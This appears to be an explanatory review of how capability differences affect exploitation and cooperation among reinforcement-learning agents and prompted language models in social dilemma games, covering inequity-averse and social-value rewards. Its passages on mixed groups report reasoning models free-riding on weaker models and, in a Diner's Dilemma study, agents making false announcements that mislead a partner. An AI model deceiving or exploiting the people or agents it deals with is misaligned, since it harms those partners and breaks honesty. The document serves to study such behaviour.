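# How capability asymmetry changes exploitation and cooperation in multi-agent reinforcement learning

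## Social dilemmas, exploitation, and the ways agents can be unequal

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Over many rounds, it adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action based on what it observes. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share one environment, and what each earns depends partly on what the others do. Researchers use these systems to model how people come to share or wreck a common resource, and to prepare for a future in which artificial agents deal with one another and with people.

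Capability asymmetry is a lasting difference between agents that affects what each can get. The difference may be in skill, learning method, compute, information or power to act. Its effects vary considerably between experiments. The stronger agent may exploit the weaker one or bring about cooperation that two weak agents would have missed, and occasionally it does worse than the weaker agent. Distinguishing these outcomes requires some terms, mostly from game theory.

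The simplest way to train several agents is to let each learn as though it were alone. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained theirs like this: each agent treats the others as part of the environment and does no reasoning about how they learn. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, call such an agent a naive learner and write its learning rule as a formula. Let θ₁ and θ₂ stand for the adjustable numbers inside two agents' policies, and V₁(θ₁, θ₂) for the total reward agent 1 can expect when the policies meet, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. At each update

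θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∇V₁(θ₁, θ₂),

where the gradient ∇ is taken over θ₁ only and δ is a small step size. In words, agent 1 nudges its policy in whichever direction raises its own reward, holding agent 2 fixed. But agent 2 is doing the same, so the θ₂ that agent 1 took as fixed has already moved.

In other experiments, the experimenter describes a game to a language model and asks for a move, without training the model on the game's rewards. Results from trained and prompted agents can look alike in a table, but only results from trained agents are evidence of what behavior the game's rewards produce.

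### The payoffs of a social dilemma

A social dilemma is a game in which everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect, but each player is tempted to defect or afraid not to. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects each choose to cooperate with the other by keeping quiet or to defect by informing. Foerster and colleagues use a version with the following payoffs for each player, which can be read as years in prison.

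| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = −1 | S = −3 |
| Player defects | T = 0 | P = −2 |

The letters stand for the reward of mutual cooperation (R), the temptation to defect on a cooperator (T), the punishment of mutual defection (P) and the sucker's payoff (S). Leibo and colleagues count a game as a social dilemma when its payoffs satisfy four conditions:

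1. R > P. Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection (−1 against −2).
2. R > S. Mutual cooperation beats cooperating alone (−1 against −3).
3. 2R > T + S. Mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other, which here would average −1.5 a round.
4. T > R, which they call greed, or P > S, which they call fear, or both.

In the prisoner's dilemma, players have both greed and fear as reasons to defect, because informing saves a suspect a year in prison whatever the other does. In Chicken, greed is the only reason, because a player gains by defecting on a cooperator but mutual defection is the worst result. In a Stag Hunt, nobody gains by defecting on a cooperator, so a player would defect only out of fear that the partner won't cooperate.

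When Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of naive learners on the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, the average payoff over 50 runs was −1.98 a round, which means that both learners defected in almost every round. Two players who follow tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying each other's last move, get −1 a round. The naive learners were equals, so asymmetry did not cause their failure, and a bad result between unequal agents is not necessarily due to their inequality.

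A sequential social dilemma is a social dilemma played over many steps. Cooperation in it is a pattern of behaviour rather than a single move, as it usually is in real life. Leibo and colleagues formally define it as a game that moves from state to state, together with two separate sets of policies, one cooperative and one defecting. To check whether a game qualifies, an experimenter takes a policy from each set, plays the four possible pairings, and records the average payoffs. The game is a sequential social dilemma if the resulting values of T, R, P and S satisfy the four conditions when play starts from at least one of its states. Sorting the policies takes some judgement because cooperativeness comes in degrees. The experimenter picks a measure of behaviour and sets two thresholds on it, and policies that fall between them belong to neither set.

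The conditions also apply, with small changes, to games with more than two players. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors as the number of cooperators grows. Fear then means that defecting yields a higher payoff when few others cooperate, and greed means that it does so when many others cooperate.

### Coins and Harvest

Two games are common in this research. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) introduced one of them, Coins. Two players, one red and one blue, move around a small grid (5×5 in the original paper) where red and blue coins appear at random. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Players cooperate by collecting only coins of their own colour, and the usual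 measure of cooperation is the share of a player's collected coins that match their colour. If both players take every coin they can, each has an expected score of zero, because each coin gives 1 point to whoever takes it and has an even chance of costing the other player 2.

Lerer and Peysakhovich trained some agents on their own reward and others on the sum of both players' rewards, then paired them in the game Coins. Two cooperators earned 68 points each, and two defectors earned 2 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 109 and the cooperator −56. These payoffs meet all four conditions, with both greed and fear present, so Coins as measured here is a prisoner's dilemma extended over many steps. Guo and colleagues found fear in their own version of Coins, but no gain from defecting on a cooperator. Their version places coins by a different rule, and their policies were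 trained differently. Either could explain the different result. The payoffs of a sequential dilemma depend on the trained policies as well as on the rules.

Harvest is a game in which agents pick apples from a shared orchard. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) built the original version, called the commons game, for up to twelve agents. Each apple gives 1 point to the agent that takes it. A picked apple can grow back, with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two squares. In the original, the probability at each step is 0.1 with more than four apples nearby, 0.05 with three or four, 0.01 with one or two, and zero with none, so a patch stripped bare stays bare until the episode ends. Guo and colleagues use lower rates (0.025 with three or more apples nearby, 0.005 with two, 0.001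 with one), so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

Agents in Harvest can also fire a beam that, in the original version, removes any agent it hits for 25 steps. The beam doesn't directly change either agent's score, but the agent that is hit can't pick apples while it is removed, and the agent that fires spends time aiming.

Cooperating in Harvest means leaving apples alone where they are sparse. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) count taking the last apples, or firing at an agent that has not defected, as defection. The dilemma arises because an agent keeps every apple it picks, while the slower regrowth affects everyone. In experiments by Perolat and colleagues, agents became good at finding apples, but at the low point of training they collected less than half as many per episode as when they had moved at random. In the open-orchard version used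 by Guo and colleagues, agents trained on their own reward earned 67 on average, compared with 420 for agents trained on the group's total.

Cooperation is harder to measure in Harvest than in Coins. Guo and colleagues count the apples left standing, which works well enough for detecting greed but overstates cooperation when agents hardly eat. Agents trained to be extremely altruistic left about 38 apples and earned a reward of 255, while those that shared a common reward left about 24 and earned 420.

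### What counts as exploitation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines the word as taking unfair advantage of someone, and most philosophers include a moral judgement in its meaning. For agents in a game, it is enough to define exploitation as gaining by leaving a partner worse off than it would be under mutual cooperation. In the mixed match in Coins, for example, the defector earned 41 points more than it would have under mutual cooperation, and its partner earned 124 fewer.

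This definition uses mutual cooperation as a proxy for fair treatment, which is reasonable in a symmetric game. But Lerer and Peysakhovich, who define cooperation as maximising the two players' total, point out that when several ways of cooperating give the same total but divide it differently, the players must also settle who gets what. Unequal agents are likely to face this problem, and any claim that one exploits the other then depends on how well the assumed division is justified.

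Exploitability, a separate concept from exploitation, is how much an opponent trained against a fixed policy can gain at its expense. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) studies it in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In these games, a policy's shortfall is the payoff that perfect play guarantees minus the policy's payoff against its worst-case opponent, and exploitability is the average shortfall across the two player positions. Finding the worst-case opponent exactly is infeasible in a large game, but a fixed policy can be treated as part of the environment, so an ordinary learning algorithm can train an opponent to beat it. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applies this method to Solly, an agent trained to play Liar's Poker. The opponents trained to beat Solly's more advanced versions won only about 0.25 units a round against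 them.

Exploitability measures how badly an agent could do against a worst-case opponent, which reveals little about its general strength. Timbers and colleagues note that a fine chess player with one hole in its defence and a player that always resigns are equally exploitable, because a worst-case opponent beats both every time. Ordinary matches, in turn, can understate exploitability. In a small poker game, a strong general-purpose opponent won 0.72 a game from an agent they had trained, whereas an opponent trained specifically against it won about 2.2, averaged over the two seats. In Coins, the pure cooperator is highly exploitable, but when it meets another cooperator it earns 68 points and is not exploited.

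Winning a zero-sum game is not exploitation in the sense that matters here either. As the encyclopedia remarks, nobody condemns a chess player for exploiting a weakness in an opponent's defence. The dilemma vocabulary does not apply because, in a symmetric zero-sum game, each player gets zero when both do the same thing. R and P are then equal, so the condition R > P fails, and there is no mutual gain that the winner could deprive the loser of.

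An unequal outcome does not prove exploitation either. Demir and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma in which one suspect has a prior conviction and serves five extra years whatever happens. If both cooperate, the suspect with the clean record gets −1 and the one with the conviction gets −6. The gap is large, but neither has taken anything from the other. If the suspect with the conviction defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets −5 and the cooperator gets −3. The exploiter has the lower score, so anyone who looked only at the final scores would misidentify the exploiter. An inequity-averse reward relies on these same scores, because it penalises an agent for earning less or more than others.

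### Three floors for the weaker agent

How well the weaker agent did depends on the baseline. Three baselines are natural: what it would have earned if both agents had cooperated (the cooperation floor), if both had defected (the defection floor), or if they had never met (the no-contact floor).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who sells a bottle of water to a hiker lost in the desert for $1,000. The hiker is better off than with no sale, but worse off than with a sale on fair terms. The encyclopedia calls such cases, where both sides gain but the terms are unfair, mutually beneficial exploitation.

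Foerster and colleagues found a result like this when they matched a naive learner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a LOLA agent, which takes into account how its own policy will change the other's next learning step. Both agents learned during play, but they were unequal in how they learned. The naive learner ended with −1.54 a round and the LOLA agent with −1.28. The table compares the naive learner's result with three simple outcomes of the game. The game's payoffs do not determine the no-contact floor, so the table uses two possible values, 0 if a suspect with no accomplice would go free and −2.5 if that suspect would get two and a half years.

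| Weaker agent's result | Cooperation floor (−1) | Defection floor (−2) | No-contact floor, if 0 | No-contact floor, if −2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate: −1 | meets | above | below | above |
| Naive learner against LOLA: −1.54 | below | above | below | above |
| Both defect: −2 | below | meets | below | above |
| Cooperates alone: −3 | below | below | below | below |

The naive learner scored better than mutual defection pays but worse than mutual cooperation pays. Whether the LOLA agent exploited it depends on the baseline for measuring the LOLA agent's gain. The LOLA agent did much better than the −1.99 that two naive learners got in the same set of runs, but worse than the −1 that mutual cooperation pays. Part of the naive learner's shortfall from −1 went to neither agent. Extortion, a strategy that makes cooperation the other player's best reply while keeping most of the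 gain, also leaves its target with a score between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation.

The no-contact floor is the easiest of the three to forget because it doesn't appear in the payoff matrix. An experimenter can often measure it by running the agent alone, as Perolat and colleagues did in Harvest, where a single agent on a small map learned to pick apples without exhausting them. This floor can be very high when the other agent is mainly a rival. Under the rules of Coins, a player alone on the board could take every coin and never lose a point, which is better than sharing the board with a perfect cooperator. In trade, the floor is lower than the payoff from cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich observe that in many economic dilemmas the safe policy is to stop dealing with the other party, so the no-contact and defection floors roughly coincide. Theories of bargaining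 start from a baseline of this sort.

### Five ways of being unequal

Agents can differ in learning method, as the LOLA agent and the naive learner did. They can also differ in compute, meaning the size of an agent's policy network or how much it searches before moving. Perolat and colleagues mixed agents with five hidden units and agents with two layers of 32. Agents can differ in information, when one sees or knows things the other does not, and in power to act, for example when one moves faster or is the only one with a beam. They can also differ in payoff, when the same event is worth more to one than to the other.

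Unequal payoffs belong on the list because they change what each agent can get and has reason to do, and because they look just like differences in skill in a table of scores. Payoff is not strictly a capability, since an agent that earns half as much per apple is no worse at picking apples. Demir and colleagues call a sequential dilemma asymmetric when any of T, R, P or S differs between two agents but both still face the dilemma.

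Learning method and compute affect how good a policy the agent learns. Information limits what the policy can respond to, power to act limits what the agent can do, and payoff determines what the result is worth. Because these differences affect separate things, one agent need not lead on all of them, and an experiment that seems to vary one sometimes varies two. The basic LOLA agent, for example, has a better learning rule and can also read the other agent's parameters, which gives it more information. Foerster and colleagues tested how much this access matters by training matched pairs of LOLA agents in Coins. About 80% of the coins the agents picked up were their own colour when they could read each other's parameters, compared with about 60% when they had to infer the parameters from behaviour.

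In one of the Coins variants of Demir and colleagues, one player earns 0.5 points per coin and the other earns 1.5. The lower-earning player is behind on payoff but can do more damage, because the higher-earning player loses 3 points when its coin is taken, while the lower-earning player loses only 1. In another variant, whenever one player takes a coin of the other's colour, only coins of its own colour appear for the next 25 steps. Demir and colleagues trained both players as naive learners. Both became selfish, and the player with this extra power earned less than its partner, because the partner took most of the coins that appeared after each theft, and the player with the power lost 2 points for each one.

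## More capacity and more reasoning: Gathering, Wolfpack and public goods games

In 2017 Leibo and colleagues enlarged their agents' networks in two games, and the agents defected more in one game and less in the other. A larger network lets an agent learn more complicated behaviour, but the agent does not always use it against others. The networks were tiny by current standards, but the explanation for the difference also helps with a newer disagreement about language models that reason before they act.

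### Gathering and Wolfpack

In Gathering, two players collect apples on a small map. An apple gives 1 point to the player who picks it and grows back after a fixed delay. Each player can also fire a beam in a straight line, and two hits remove the other player from the game for a set time. Firing earns no points and only helps a player by temporarily removing a rival for the apples, so Leibo and colleagues treated frequent firing as defection. They measured aggression as the number of times a player fired divided by the time both players were in the game.

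Wolfpack has two wolves and a prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, and the reward is larger if both are in range. The measure of defection is two minus the average number of wolves in range at a capture, which is 1 if the wolves always hunt alone and 0 if they always hunt together. The wolves learned two ways to cooperate. They either met first and then hunted together, or the wolf that found the prey waited for the other before touching it.

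Each player was a deep Q-network, a neural network that takes in the player's view of the map and estimates, for each of eight possible actions, how much reward will follow. The standard network had two hidden layers of 32 units. In training, a player mostly took the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one, and it corrected its estimates by the rule

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

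Here s is what the player sees, a is its action, r is the reward that follows, s′ is what it sees next, and α is a step size. The maximum runs over the next actions a′. The discount rate γ sets the weight given to future rewards. At the standard value of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. Both players were naive learners.

Leibo and colleagues first varied the environment. In Gathering, players fired more when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the rival for longer. In Wolfpack, wolves hunted together more when the group reward was larger. Most versions of Gathering that were social dilemmas had the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Some versions of Wolfpack did too, while others had those of Chicken or a Stag Hunt.

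### What is hard to learn

In a third experiment, they varied the agents instead.

| Change to the agents | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount rate (later rewards count for more) | rises | rises |
| Larger store of past experience to train on | falls | falls |
| Larger network | rises | falls |

In Gathering, hitting a rival takes time now and brings extra apples later, so only an agent that values later apples has a reason to learn it. This effect of the discount rate may be surprising, because patience usually supports cooperation in the theory of repeated games, where a patient player has more to lose from retaliation. Naive learners, however, don't reason about retaliation. Where apples were very plentiful, even patient agents did not learn to fire, since they could not have picked the extra apples anyway.

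The store of experience held 100,000 steps in the standard version and a million in the larger one. A larger store gives an agent more examples of how the other player behaves. Leibo and colleagues suggest that this helps more with dodging the beam than with aiming it in Gathering, and that it gives the wolves more opportunity to learn to hunt together in Wolfpack.

Larger networks led to more defection in Gathering but more cooperation in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the extra capacity helped agents learn whichever behaviour was harder. In Gathering, collecting apples peacefully requires almost no attention to the other player, whereas hitting a moving rival with a beam is difficult. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is easy and coordinating with a partner is difficult. The researchers did not measure the difficulty of each behaviour separately, but their interpretation fits the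 opposite effects in two games with the same kind of payoff matrix.

Leibo and colleagues compared agents with different network sizes, but they report no games between a large network and a small one. Their experiment is therefore evidence about the effect of capacity only when the players have the same amount of it. It didn't test whether a large network would exploit a small one in Gathering, though the account above gives some reason to worry that it would.

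### Language models that reason first

The nearest counterpart today to a larger network is a reasoning model, a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Several groups have compared reasoning models with ordinary language models in social dilemmas. All of these experiments prompt the models rather than train them on the game.

The usual test is a public goods game. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a version in which four players get 100 points each and either keep them or put them into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and splits it equally, so each player gets back only 50 of the 100 points it contributes. The number of free riders (players that keep their points) determines what everyone earns in a round.

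| Free riders | Each free rider earns | Each contributor earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 200 | 800 |
| 1 | 250 | 150 | 700 |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 600 |
| 3 | 150 | 50 | 500 |
| 4 | 100 | – | 400 |

A free rider always earns 100 points more than a contributor in the same group. But it earns more than the 200 points of full cooperation only if it is the only free rider.

Li and Shirado began with OpenAI's GPT-4o in a one-round game. It contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly. When they made it write out five or six steps of reasoning first, the rate fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps it was 33%. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer and choose again had a similar effect. The model wrote its own steps, and in one trial the last step was to "ensure self-interest", which the game's instructions had not mentioned.

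They then compared ordinary and reasoning models from four developers, with 100 trials of each game. The table gives the number of trials in which the model cooperated.

| Ordinary model / reasoning model | Public goods game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 96 / 20 | 95 / 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 100 / 2 | 96 / 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 23 / 0 | 3 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off / on | 99 / 93 | 100 / 96 |

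Cooperation was lower with reasoning in every row, but the size of the drop varied widely. Only the Claude row compares the same model with reasoning switched on and off, and its drop is small. The other rows each compare two separately released models, which Li and Shirado assume share most of their training. DeepSeek-V3 was uncooperative even without extended reasoning.

Fear of being exploited could explain some of the free riding in these games, but it cannot explain why reasoning also reduced giving in the dictator game, in which a model decides how much of 100 points to give a partner who has no move to make. The average gift fell in all four model families, for example from 49 to 28 points for DeepSeek and from 41 to 32 for Claude.

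*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern. Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds, each receiving 20 tokens a round, and contributions were multiplied by 1.6 before being split. Every round, each agent also chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group without sanctions. Among ordinary models, average contributions ranged from 13.7 tokens for GPT-4o to 18.7 for Llama 3.3 70B, close to the 18.3 of human players in an earlier experiment with the same design. Among reasoning models, they ranged from 5.4 for o1-mini to 12.6 for o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting. Llama still cooperated and o1-mini still defected when the researchers changed the game's parameters and told it as a story.

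### Who earns more in a mixed group

Testing whether one kind of model exploits another requires mixed groups, so Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 together in groups of four, in every proportion, for ten rounds of the public goods game. They did not tell the models how many rounds there would be. The capability gap here is in the models' training and in how much computation they spend on a decision.

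In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it contributed less and shared in what GPT-4o put in. The group's total fell with each o1 added. Groups of four GPT-4o agents averaged 3,932 points, and groups of four o1 agents averaged 740. These figures appear to be each group's gain over the points it was given, and that gain cannot exceed 4,000 in ten rounds.

The two models also changed each other's behavior. GPT-4o contributed less over the rounds and o1 somewhat more, until they behaved much alike. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o began by contributing 95% of the time and o1 20%, and by the end the group as a whole contributed less than 50% of the time.

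At those starting rates, an o1 in an evenly mixed group would expect 195 points in the first round and a GPT-4o 120. An o1 in a group of four o1s would also expect only 120, so it does much better with generous partners. But a GPT-4o in a group of four GPT-4os would expect about 195, the same as o1 in the mixed group. o1's lead in the mixed group therefore came entirely from its partners' losses, and once their contributions fell, it was worse off than a member of an all-GPT-4o group. Only a lone free rider can expect to earn more than it would under full cooperation, and only while the others keep contributing.

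A more recent experiment with mixed groups found larger losses for the weaker side. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five agents played ten rounds of the Diner's Dilemma, in which each diner orders a cheap or an expensive meal and all split the bill equally. Before ordering, the agents took turns announcing what they would choose, but they were free to order something else. Each agent earns 3.00 if everyone orders the cheap meal and 2.00 if everyone orders the expensive one.

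| Group | The single Llama earns | Each of the others earns |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick with four GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Llama 4 Maverick with four Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.02 | 2.62 |

Five Llamas playing together earned 2.99 each, while five GPTs earned 2.00 each. In a group of one Llama and four GPTs, the Llama therefore earned less than it would have under mutual defection. The GPTs that took advantage of it earned more than they would have in an all-GPT group, but less than the players in an all-Llama group. The mixed group earned 10.3 in total, compared with 10 for five GPTs and about 15 for five Llamas.

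Shi and colleagues trace the gap to how the models treat announcements. When the others announced that they would order the cheap meal, Llama ordered it, and the others then ordered the expensive one. Llama earned even less when it announced last, after hearing everyone else, with earnings falling to 0.23 among GPTs and −0.10 among Claudes. The extra information made it worse off because it acted on false announcements. The gaps were much smaller in the other games they tested, and at most 0.45 in a public goods game. The three models differ in developer, size and training as well as in reasoning, so the study cannot show that reasoning caused the gaps.

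### Is reasoning the cause?

The most direct test is to switch reasoning on and off with everything else fixed. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, ten of which measured cooperation. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without extended thinking and 39.3% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without it and 26.5% with it. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 (36.6% against 31.0%), the reverse of what Li and Shirado found for that pair. One difference is that most of Affonso's games lasted ten rounds, so a model that defected early could lose out in later rounds.

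Across all 25 models, the rate ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso found that a model's developer predicted its rate better than its size, generation or reasoning did. This comparison is less reliable than the matched pairs because the largest models played only against scripted opponents, while the smaller ones also played against one another. Still, OpenAI's small models became much less cooperative from one generation to the next, while Google's Flash models became more cooperative.

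*Corrupted by Reasoning* also contains counterexamples. The average contribution of o3-mini rose with its reasoning setting, from 9.3 tokens at low to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run at the high setting. Its earnings fell from 43.7 tokens a round to 41.5 and then 37.0, which is less than the 40 that universal free riding would have paid. Over the same settings, it increasingly used punishment relative to reward. A group can contribute more and still earn less, which is a reason not to judge these models by contributions alone.

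General capability is also a poor predictor of cooperation. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tests eight models, each in groups of ten identical agents, on a task where agents lose nothing by helping others. The models' scores on a public chatbot ranking hardly correlated with their groups' results (r = 0.16), although eight models are too few to rule out a moderate link. Groups of o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while groups of the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Cooperation can also collapse without explicit reasoning. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning switched off cooperated 99% of the time in a prisoner's dilemma when it saw one past round, but 25% of the time when it saw 80.

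Much of the disagreement makes sense once the partner's behaviour is taken into account. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) had models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. Some partners were generous, rewarding cooperation and often forgiving defection, while others were extortionate. Older models without extended reasoning cooperated about 74% of the time with generous partners and much less with extortionate ones. They also responded to the partner's stated reputation and to pictures of its facial expression. Reasoning models (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) relied more narrowly on the partner's strategy and reputation. De Melo and colleagues note that the two generations also differ in size, training data and safety training. In a control game where cooperating gave the highest payoff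 whatever the other player did, the reasoning models cooperated almost uniformly and the older models did not, so some of the older models' choices had little to do with the payoffs.

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on small open models over 30 rounds. The three reasoning models cooperated an average of 29 percentage points more with generous partners than with extortionate ones, though one of the three barely distinguished between them. Two non-reasoning models made no such distinction on average, and one, Llama 3.1 8B, became more cooperative after its partner had exploited it. Such a model does well with others like it but is easy for any other partner to exploit. The reasoning models protected themselves against extortion, but those games tended to end in mutual defection, with low scores for both sides.

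Leibo and colleagues' account of network size may also apply to reasoning in language models. Many ordinary language models seem to contribute by default in a one-round game, and it takes some calculation to see that keeping the points yields more. In a long game, the harder strategy is to keep cooperating only with partners who reciprocate. Extra reasoning would then lead to defection in the one-round game and selective cooperation in the long one. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) makes a related theoretical argument that an agent reasoning only about the current round should generally fail to sustain cooperation, while one that infers its partner's strategy and evaluates future play should succeed.

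The prompt can determine which of these an agent does. Jung and colleagues noticed that reasoning models often worked out only the payoff of a single round, so they added a sentence reminding the model that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total over the game. With this reminder, the gap between Qwen3-8B's cooperation with generous partners and with extortionate ones rose from 53 to 80 points, and its cooperation with generous partners became steadier. The same sentence did not help the ordinary model they tried, which remained as easy to exploit as before.

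Other wording matters too, and it varies between the studies. Shi and colleagues told every agent to maximise its own outcome, whereas Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave no goal. Li and Shirado told the models that future interaction was uncertain, which makes it harder to reason about a long game. The language of the prompt also had an effect in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), where cooperation in a public goods game began at roughly 40–60% in both English and Vietnamese but often fell faster and further in Vietnamese.

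## Inequity-averse rewards between unequal agents

Agents that learn only from their own reward tend to exhaust a shared orchard. One well-known attempt to prevent this is inequity aversion, which changes the reward to penalise an agent for earning less, or more, than the others. This can lead equal agents to cooperate, but when agents are unequal, it can give the poorer ones a reason to attack richer ones that are already cooperating.

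### Envy and guilt

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed inequity aversion in 1999 as a model of how people behave in laboratory games. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, turned it into a reward for trained agents. In a game with many steps, two agents that do equally well rarely earn their points at the same moment, so a step-by-step comparison would find inequality all the time. Hughes and colleagues instead compared running totals in which older rewards gradually fade. Agent i's smoothed reward at step t is

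e_i(t) = γλ · e_i(t − 1) + r_i(t),

where r_i(t) is the reward it has just received, γ is the discount rate and λ is a second factor that controls how fast old rewards fade. The agent then learns from the modified reward

u_i = r_i − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(e_j − e_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(e_i − e_j, 0),

where N is the number of agents and both sums run over all the other agents j. The first penalty grows as others pull ahead, and the second grows as they fall behind. Hughes and colleagues loosely call them envy and guilt. Their strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05, which makes being behind 100 times as costly as being ahead by the same amount. Every agent could see the smoothed rewards of all the others.

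They trained groups of five agents in Harvest and in a game called Cleanup. The agents had the same abilities and differed at most in these penalties. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only while a nearby river is clean enough. Waste keeps building up in the river. An agent can remove some of it, but must leave the apples to do so and earns nothing for the work, so each agent is tempted to let the others clean. In both games an agent could also fine another, at a cost of 1 point to itself and 50 to the target. (In the original Harvest, the beam removed its target instead.)

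Agents without a guilt or envy penalty did badly in both Cleanup and Harvest. The guilt penalty helped a lot in Cleanup, where groups of five agents with the penalty learned to have two members clean regularly. It helped only a little in Harvest. The envy penalty didn't help in Cleanup but helped a lot in Harvest, even when only one of the five agents had it.

Guilt gives an agent a reason to cooperate only when enough others already do, because an agent feels guilt only when others have earned less than it has. Suppose a free rider in Cleanup picks 10 apples in the time a cleaner picks 6. If the other four agents all clean, the free rider's average lead is 4. If only one of them cleans, its average lead is 1, and if none do, it has no lead and feels no guilt. Hughes and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a formal argument for large groups, in which guilt lowers a defector's payoff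 in proportion to the share of cooperators. They also describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable", since a group needed many of them to sustain cooperation.

Envy works through punishment, which a single agent can carry out. In Harvest, an envious agent falls behind neighbours that strip the trees. With α = 5 and five agents, a neighbour's lead of 10 reduces the envious agent's reward by 12.5 points at every step. The agent can erase that lead by fining the neighbour, which reduces its own reward by 1. The neighbours then learn to avoid overpicking because they are fined as they do it. In Cleanup, a fine may discourage an agent from staying in the field, but it does not directly make cleaning more attractive.

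Timing appears to matter for both the guilt and envy penalties. When Hughes and colleagues delayed them, guilt stopped helping in Cleanup and envy stopped helping in Harvest. An immediate penalty can teach an agent not to overpick long before it could learn this from the collapse of the orchard. In Harvest, groups with envious agents ate many more apples but lost much of the benefit to fines from punishment.

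Results with only two agents are less encouraging. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of equal agents in a harder version of Cleanup, where cleaning failed half the time. Inequity aversion raised equality from 0.34 to 0.60, on a scale where 1 means identical earnings. But the pair cleaned no more than a selfish pair, and its joint income rose only from 0.12 to 0.14 points a step. Instead, the free rider mostly left some of the apples to its partner. In Harvest, an inequity-averse pair earned less than a selfish one (0.43 against 0.49).

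### Social value orientation

A second method gives each agent a target for how rewards should be divided. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, took the idea of social value orientation from psychology and expressed it as an angle. An agent's reward angle is

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward).

The angle is 0° if the agent gets everything, 45° if it earns as much as the average of the others, and 90° if the others get everything. The agent learns from

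u = r − w · |θ_target − θ|,

where w sets the strength of the preference. As with inequity aversion, the comparison uses smoothed rewards.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five for each game. In some populations all agents had the same target, while in others the targets varied around a mean. The agents differed in what they were rewarded for, but not in ability. The games were Cleanup and a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples, where a patch stops producing apples once its last one is gone. The table gives the average total reward, with equality in brackets.

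| Targets in the population | Harvest with patches | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| All 45° (equal shares) | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| All 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 (0.95) | 6 (0.38) |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

Agents that aimed for equal shares did little better than selfish ones. This may be because if everyone overpicks to the same extent, everyone's angle is 45° and the formula penalizes nobody. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in their versions of these games. Agents with a 45° target earned 51 in Cleanup, compared with 1,411 for those with a 90° target. In Coins, however, they earned 160, almost as much as the 162 earned with a 90° target. A theft in Coins immediately creates inequality between thief and victim, whereas everyone in Harvest or Cleanup can become equally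 poor.

Populations of pure altruists earned a lot of reward but divided it very unequally. Each agent preferred that the others have the apples, and most ended up working for the group while a few specialised in collecting the reward.

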